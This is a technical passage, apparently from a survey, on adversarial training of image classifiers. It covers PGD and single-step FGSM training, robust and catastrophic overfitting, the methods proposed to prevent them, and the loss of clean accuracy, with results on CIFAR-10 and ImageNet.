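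A subtler problem arises when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose their weight gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the worst loss goes up. Mądry and colleagues had concluded that a step against the gradient at any maximiser would lower the worst loss, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that computes several adversarial examples per update and looks for a similar combination of their gradients.

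The case for the simpler gradient is mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that the method works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

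### The training loop and its cost

Training handles images in small groups called mini-batches. For one mini-batch, the loop is:

```
given: weights θ, images x with labels y,
       budget ε, attack step α, number of steps K, learning rate η

δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)
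    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
G ← gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
θ ← θ − η · G
```

The weights stay fixed during the K attack steps and change only in the last line, so the attack on the next mini-batch uses the new weights. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within an update, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used settings that are typical for CIFAR-10:

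- a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255
- mini-batches of 128 images
- 200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images
- a learning rate of 0.1, divided by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150
- weight decay of 0.0005

Other versions change parts of the loop. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general algorithm with separate choices for the starting perturbation, the attack, the labels, the loss and the learning-rate schedule. It also allows the attack to target a different network from the one being trained.

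The attack accounts for most of the computation. Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the scores and the loss, and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more of each. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes eleven pairs of passes per update, instead of the one pair in ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs with mini-batches of 128 amount to 78,200 updates. Ten-step adversarial training needs about 860,000 pairs of passes for these updates, compared with 78,200 for ordinary training. The 40-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST requires 41 times as many passes as ordinary training. This amount of computation explains the interest in training with a single attack step.

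### The first results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3. With PGD training at the same ε, it correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack.

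For CIFAR-10, they trained two residual networks (a standard design for image classification), one with layers about ten times as wide as the other's. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD, 7 steps | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
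| Wide | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to nearly 50%, but lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" concludes that robust classification needs larger networks. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point can move by up to ε along each axis, it can land anywhere in a square around its original position, and the line may cut through some of these squares. Separating the squares then takes a more complicated boundary. The paper's MNIST experiments started with a network that had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but after PGD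 training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell.

On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network improved accuracy mostly on unperturbed images. Accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on those images but by only 2.1 points under 20-step PGD.

MNIST also allowed a shortcut, thresholding pixel values, that colour photographs do not. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust MNIST network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, raising a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3 does not change the filter's output. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image,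 so the thresholds were evidently only part of what the robust network had learned.

These scores are now out of date. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) lists a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues (2023) with 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Robust overfitting

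Networks with ordinary training usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, long after they have fitted the training images perfectly. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide network and measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8%. Then it declined, and it ended at 48.6%. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising all the while. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting, and they observed it on four datasets:

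| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet figure is the least certain because accuracy varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch. Under an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell less, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

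Clean accuracy does not reveal robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 86.6% at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Attacking the training images does not reveal the problem either, because the network becomes increasingly resistant to those attacks. Such a test does reveal catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in single-step training, which a PGD attack on the training images exposes immediately.

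The remedy is early stopping, which means attacking a set of held-out images during training and keeping the checkpoint that has the highest robust accuracy on them. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network. The checkpoint chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images, nearly the same as the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run.

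None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better on its own than early stopping. Penalties on large weights gave a final robust accuracy of 44.8% or 47.0%, depending on the penalty. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak accuracy and made the later decline more gradual, but did not prevent it. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their accuracy also declined afterwards. Adding half a million images labelled by an ordinary classifier did help when combined with early stopping, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

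Robust overfitting also changes how to interpret earlier comparisons. The paper that introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reported a robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers took as a clear advance on PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on an early checkpoint and that training TRADES to completion gave only 49.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% on the same architecture and under the same attack. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 is close to the end-of-training figure in the replication, so it probably understates what their method could do.

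### Cross-entropy as the attacker's objective

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the training objective. Attackers and defenders both care about classification errors, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. Researchers therefore replace it with cross-entropy, which, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count. The defender can limit errors by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise it without causing more errors.

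An attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an error, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. For example, a ten-class network might receive two perturbations of the same image. Under perturbation A, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, but the loss is 2.21. Under perturbation B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so maximising the loss selects A.

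Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this holds only as the number of classes grows without bound. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a mistake, so the attack can raise the loss without causing one only below that level. Since adversarial training keeps losses on attacked images low, the problem may still arise often.

Their alternative gives the two sides different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the margin

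Mⱼ = (score of class j) − (score of the correct class)

and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. A positive margin means that the network misclassifies the image. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the chosen perturbation, as before. Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack also works on differences between scores; Robey and colleagues bring the idea into training. They call the attack BETA, for Best Targeted Attack, and the training method BETA-AT. If the attacker could maximise every margin exactly, the method would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. In practice it uses gradient steps and can get stuck as PGD does.

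The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and attacked both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the last one. PGD-40 in the table is a PGD attack with 40 steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy, best / last | Accuracy under PGD-40, best / last | Accuracy under APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% / 83.21% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
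| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% / 85.30% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% / 81.72% | 49.20% / 48.70% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

BETA-AT lost almost nothing between its best and last checkpoints, whereas PGD training lost 6.5 points under PGD-40. At their best checkpoints, the two ten-step methods differed by only 0.04 points under APGD, though BETA-AT's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. BETA-AT runs a ten-step attack for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes, which takes about 90 forward and backward passes before each weight update, compared with ten for PGD. For robustness alone, PGD training with early stopping achieves much the same result with far less computation.

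In one row of the table, the last PGD-trained checkpoint was more accurate under APGD than under PGD-40, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. The APGD figures may therefore be too high, and the researchers did not report AutoAttack results for the networks they had trained.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong attack objective. Their experiments show that changing the objective can prevent it, at least for one architecture and one dataset. But Rice and colleagues kept cross-entropy, added half a million images and saw no severe overfitting, so a shortage of data probably contributes as well.

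### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

The min-max objective covers only changes within its permitted region, so a network trained for one budget ε can fail at a slightly larger one. Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks with other budgets and found that accuracy at smaller values of ε was equal to or higher than at the training value. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the value used in training.

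Their results for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST looked better. Although trained only against ℓ∞ changes, the network kept what they called "quite good" accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels fully white. But they measured this with PGD, and a pixel below a filter's threshold has a zero gradient through that filter, so the result may partly reflect gradient masking.

Rotations and colour shifts lie even further outside the permitted region. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black value at a sharp edge white, a change of 255 levels when the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows eight, and nothing in the training objective protects against this. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that rotations and translations fool leading image classifiers, and that changing hue and saturation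 without changing brightness can cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. Those findings concern image classifiers in general, so they show how serious such changes are but not how much PGD training helps.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of visible change protects against related kinds. They added semi-transparent geometric patterns to half of the ImageNet training images and fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks for three epochs. The protection carried over to patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Six people who classified similarly masked images averaged above 93% accuracy even at the hardest setting, so the masks had not destroyed the content. The patterns did not come from PGD, but the experiment shows that learned protection can fail to transfer even between two versions of the same mask.

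An obvious response is to include several kinds of change in the inner problem. The trainer runs a separate attack for each kind, for example one under an ℓ∞ budget and one under an ℓ2 budget, and updates the weights on whichever result has the highest loss. With three ten-step attacks, each update takes about 31 forward and backward passes. The network must also resist perturbations from several differently shaped regions at once, which is harder than resisting those from any one region.

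Defended models still do poorly when tested against many attacks. Talluri summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When scored only on the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average scores had improved. This is a severe test, since a model can resist 179 of the 180 settings and still fail. In his own 2026 tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of perturbation.

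Dai and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with continual robust training. This method adds new attacks over time and uses a penalty on the network's raw scores to preserve its resistance to earlier ones. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks, all drawn from a fixed list. Talluri points out that the method offers no guarantee against kinds of attack not used in training.

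## Training with single-step FGSM examples

Training with a single FGSM step takes two forward-backward passes per weight update, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD training. Researchers trained networks on FGSM examples years before PGD training existed, abandoned the method when iterative attacks broke those networks, and returned to it in 2020 with a small change.

### The mixed loss of 2014

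Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that combines each clean image with its FGSM version:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" weights the loss on the clean image by α and the loss on its FGSM version by 1 − α, with α set to 0.5 in all its experiments. An image with a clean loss of 0.1 and an FGSM loss of 1.5 therefore contributes 0.8 to the training loss. The paper recomputes the FGSM images throughout training so that they are based on the model's current weights.

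Training with FGSM examples lowered the error on clean MNIST test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it. Adversarial training also lowered this kind of network's error on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on an ordinarily trained network, slightly more than when the images were computed on its own weights. Athalye and colleagues later listed black-box attacks that succeed more often than white-box attacks as a sign of gradient masking.

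### Label leaking and a bent loss surface

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each mini-batch with adversarial versions. They drew a separate ε of up to 16 intensity levels for each image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. They called this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label, and a network can learn to identify the label from the pattern. They therefore switched to a step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which doesn't require the correct label.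 Accuracy on the altered images then stayed below clean accuracy, at 73.4% compared with 77.3%.

The predictable pattern may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even when the attack never used the true label. Some small perturbations in the direction that should raise the loss lowered it slightly.

Removing the leak did not make the networks robust to iterative attacks. At ε = 8, a network trained on least-likely-class steps classified about 74% of single-step images correctly, but only 3.0% of images from the iterative version of the same attack, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Against the basic iterative method, the trained network scored 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit. However, they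 found that iterative examples rarely transfer between networks, which suggested that a black-box attacker would have difficulty using them.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this confidence was misplaced. Single-step training lowers the loss only at the point that the attack reaches. The loss there can be low because it is low throughout the permitted region, or because the loss surface bends near each image so that the gradient no longer leads to a harmful change. Such bending can defeat the attack, as in the earlier example where the loss changes by δ − δ² and FGSM overshoots the highest point.

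"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reports attacks on the adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, with each pixel changed by at most 16/256. A single step towards the least likely class, computed on the network's own weights, caused an error rate of 26.6%. The same attack computed on a different, undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3%. Moving each pixel by half the allowed amount in a random direction before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps caused an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

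### Borrowing examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the network's influence over the attack used to train it. To address this, their method, ensemble adversarial training, generates the adversarial examples for each mini-batch from either the current network or one of a set of other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples from the fixed networks by changing its own loss surface.

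Ensemble adversarial training did well against black-box attacks. The researchers tested one ImageNet architecture, Inception ResNet v2, on 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The worst error rate over these attacks was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the ensemble method. On clean images, the ensemble method raised the error rate only from 19.6% to 20.2% compared with ordinary training. The ensemble network also won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defended networks.

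The ensemble networks did about as badly as the earlier ones against white-box iterative attacks. PGD training was still the only one of these methods that had worked well against an attacker who knows the weights.

### The random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training by starting the attack from a random point near the original image. They add a random change between −ε and ε to every pixel value, take one step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the total change to between −ε and ε. With ε = 8/255, the best step size they report is α = 10/255.

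Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random first step on MNIST, but the network reached only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Their random step had a fixed size. When it and the FGSM step each use half the budget ε, each pixel value ends up either unchanged or exactly ε away from the original. A uniform random start also produces changes in between, which Wong and colleagues thought explained their own method's success.

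The other influence was "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses a single backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updates the weights and the perturbation together. It repeats this several times on each mini-batch and carries the perturbation over to the next. To offset the repeats, it makes fewer passes through the data, so the total computation matches that of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues suspected that free training's robustness came mainly from starting each attack with a nonzero perturbation.

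The comparison used CIFAR-10, a perturbation limit of 8/255, and a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Every model in the table below was trained with two general speed-ups, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
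| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

In Wong and colleagues' results, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than FGSM training with a random start when both used the new schedule, which does not quite support their conclusion that the two methods are equally effective. The 46.06% robust accuracy of FGSM training does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training. The new schedule also accounts for much of the time saved. The original PGD training code, which used a different architecture, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. With the new schedule, PGD training took 69 minutes and FGSM training took 12.

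The robustness was real, at least on a small scale. Wong and colleagues computed exact robust accuracy, which gradient masking cannot distort, for small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD attack in 12 hours, compared with 43.3% in 52 hours for free training.

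### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a budget of 8/255 and FGSM without a random start. For 22 epochs nothing looked wrong. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was finding nearly the worst change. Around epoch 23, within a single epoch (391 updates if mini-batches hold 128 images), three things happened:

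- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Gradient alignment measures how close the loss is to linear within the permitted region. It is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point in that region. If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the signs agree. If they are (3, 4) and (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and a step based on the signs of the first gradient moves the second pixel in the direction that lowers the loss at the random point. After the collapse, the gradient at the image therefore gave almost no information about the loss where the FGSM step ended.

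The jump in FGSM accuracy makes the collapse easy to miss. Anyone who monitors training with the training attack sees a sudden improvement.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure at a perturbation size of 10/255 in a shallow network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 back to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find specific filters that caused the failure.

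They also disputed that the random start helps by varying the perturbations. Forcing every pixel to move by exactly ε limits that variety, but PGD training with this restriction reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argued that random starts followed by clipping help by making the whole perturbation shorter, because the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the average length equals that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. They trained with this plain step and no random start, stopping each run early. Robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step of 8/255.

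*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third explanation, that the random start lets a network recover from small collapses. In its experiments, FGSM training with a random start failed after about 15,000 mini-batches. FGSM training without a random start kept working if a few mini-batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

The random start delays collapse but does not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. In their ImageNet experiments, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, whereas training with the random start failed after three epochs at 6/255. They did not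 repeat the ImageNet experiments over many random seeds, so the worse result with the random start could be due to chance.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a collapse in PGD accuracy during FGSM training is to attack a small batch of training images with PGD periodically and stop training when accuracy on them collapses. Wong and colleagues used this method to salvage a network from plain FGSM training, but it had only 71.1% accuracy on clean images and 38.9% under PGD because training had ended too soon.

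GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to

1 − cos(∇xL(θ, x, y), ∇xL(θ, x + η, y))

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and grows as they diverge, so the network pays for bending its loss surface. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, and at 8/255 in runs of 200 epochs. The drawback is time. Lowering the penalty means differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. That is roughly the cost of six pairs of passes per update, a little over half that of ten-step PGD.

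Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compare outputs instead of gradients. They found that the network's raw scores on FGSM images and on iterative adversarial images are close early in training and diverge once gradient masking begins. One of their regularizers penalizes the difference between the two sets of scores.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no penalty. It adds stronger noise to the image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result back to the budget. If the noise raises a pixel value by six levels and the step adds eight, clipping would cut the change to eight, but N-FGSM trains on the full 14. The method is hard to reconcile with the explanation that shorter perturbations prevent the collapse, because its perturbations are on average longer than the FGSM step alone.

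Abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER) targets individual images. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls an adversarial example abnormal if it works against the attack's objective, so that the step that should have raised the loss fails to mislead the network. Training on such examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. In Lin's experiments at 16/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch. AAER adds a penalty that suppresses abnormal examples, and Lin reports that this prevents the collapse. Abnormal examples closely resemble those behind label leaking, where the attack also made images easier to classify.

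### Error amplification and the remaining gap

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for the images that trigger the collapse. They sorted each CIFAR-10 mini-batch by the network's confidence in the correct class, split it into four groups, and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when the highest-confidence group received the larger budget. A collapse became more likely when the lowest-confidence group did, and the network already misclassified most of the images in that group. When they split the batch into 32 groups instead, halving the budget for the lowest-confidence group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. Strong attacks on images that the network already misclassifies seem to reinforce its mistakes.

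Distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG) sets a separate perturbation budget for each image. In the reported settings, with mini-batches of 128, about eight images with the highest confidence get 12/255, about eight with the lowest get 4/255, and the rest keep 8/255. For misclassified images, DDG also changes the training label, adding weight to the correct class and subtracting some from the most likely wrong class. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack step.

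Zhao and colleagues compared DDG with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows results from the best checkpoint of each run. FGSM-PGK is a single-step method that starts from an earlier adversarial perturbation instead of random noise. MART and LAS-AWP are refinements of PGD training.

| Training | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
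|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 83.69% | 45.96% | 42.80% |
| GradAlign | 1 | 80.45% | 47.63% | 43.92% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.35% | 48.51% | 44.54% |
| FGSM-PGK | 1 | 81.52% | 55.36% | 48.94% |
| DDG | 1 | 82.67% | 59.33% | 48.08% |
| MART | 10 | 82.03% | 53.53% | 47.74% |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 82.92% | 55.20% | 49.46% |

GradAlign and N-FGSM improved on the random start by one to two points under AutoAttack but lost about three points of clean accuracy. The comparison does not include AAER.

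Under PGD, DDG appears to beat even the ten-step methods by at least four points. Under AutoAttack, it falls 1.4 points behind LAS-AWP and 0.9 behind FGSM-PGK. DDG's accuracy is 11.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 3.2-point drop for FGSM with a random start. This large drop suggests that PGD optimizes poorly on DDG's loss surface, so DDG's accuracy under PGD is an unreliable measure of its robustness.

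On this evidence, the best single-step method trails the best ten-step method by about half a point at 8/255, and GradAlign and N-FGSM trail it by about five points. Zhao and colleagues did not include plain PGD training. On harder datasets, the gap between DDG and LAS-AWP under AutoAttack was 0.7 points for CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

According to Zhao and colleagues, DDG needs about a tenth of the computation of the ten-step methods. That ratio matches the number of attack steps, but each method also needs a forward and backward pass to update the weights. Including that pair of passes, the saving is closer to a factor of five. The timings of Wong and colleagues are consistent with this count. Seven-step PGD uses eight pairs of passes and FGSM uses two, and an epoch took 105 seconds with PGD and 25 with FGSM, a ratio of about four.

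All these attacks used a budget of 8/255. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 30.7% accuracy under PGD for ten-step PGD training and 22.2% for FGSM training with a random start and early stopping.

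## The loss of clean accuracy: its size and its causes

Adversarial training with FGSM or PGD usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Many papers report a new model's clean and robust accuracy but not the same network's clean accuracy after ordinary training, so readers cannot tell how much was lost. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some argue that any robust classifier must lose clean accuracy, while others attribute the loss to small datasets or current training methods.

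### The size of the loss

*VanillaBench*, which appeared in July 2026, supplies the missing comparison for its 186 RobustBench models. For each model, it subtracts the accuracy of an ordinarily trained reference model from the robust model's clean accuracy. It uses several references:

- the best ordinary model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, as well as the median model and the median of the top ten
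- the best ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's year
- an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one if no published figure exists

The table gives the average loss in percentage points. The last column leaves out models that could be compared only with a similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best model | Loss against the median model | Loss against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
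|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models lose an average of 12.01 points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%, and 7.59 points compared with ordinary models of matched architecture. Part of the larger figure reflects the choice of network, since many of the robust models are wide residual networks, which reach 95% to 96% with ordinary training. The two averages also cover slightly different sets of models. The matched comparison must exclude one robust model with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, because the largest loss in that comparison is 15.76 points. Without that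 model, the 12.01-point average would be about 11.6.

The matched figure is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but it is rough. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a proxy as the reference. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is matched with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would do better with ordinary training, the proxy understates the loss. Exact matches alone give a slightly larger loss on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on CIFAR-100, but CIFAR-100 has only ten exact matches. The reference accuracies also come from published results, so matching doesn't remove differences in training recipes.

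The most robust models lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust at 8/255 average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the gap for the ten most robust is 21.21 points. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra training data, so better training methods cannot fully explain the smaller loss.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with several perturbation budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training, 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Filling half of each mini-batch with clean images raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. On MNIST, they found no loss of clean accuracy at ε = 0.1 and a loss of about two points at ε = 0.3.

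### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is for an artificial task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features rather than on x₁.

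An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves each one's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign because a shift of 0.06 is far too small to make +1 negative.

The theorem states that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

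δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% means δ = 0.01, so robust accuracy is at most 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

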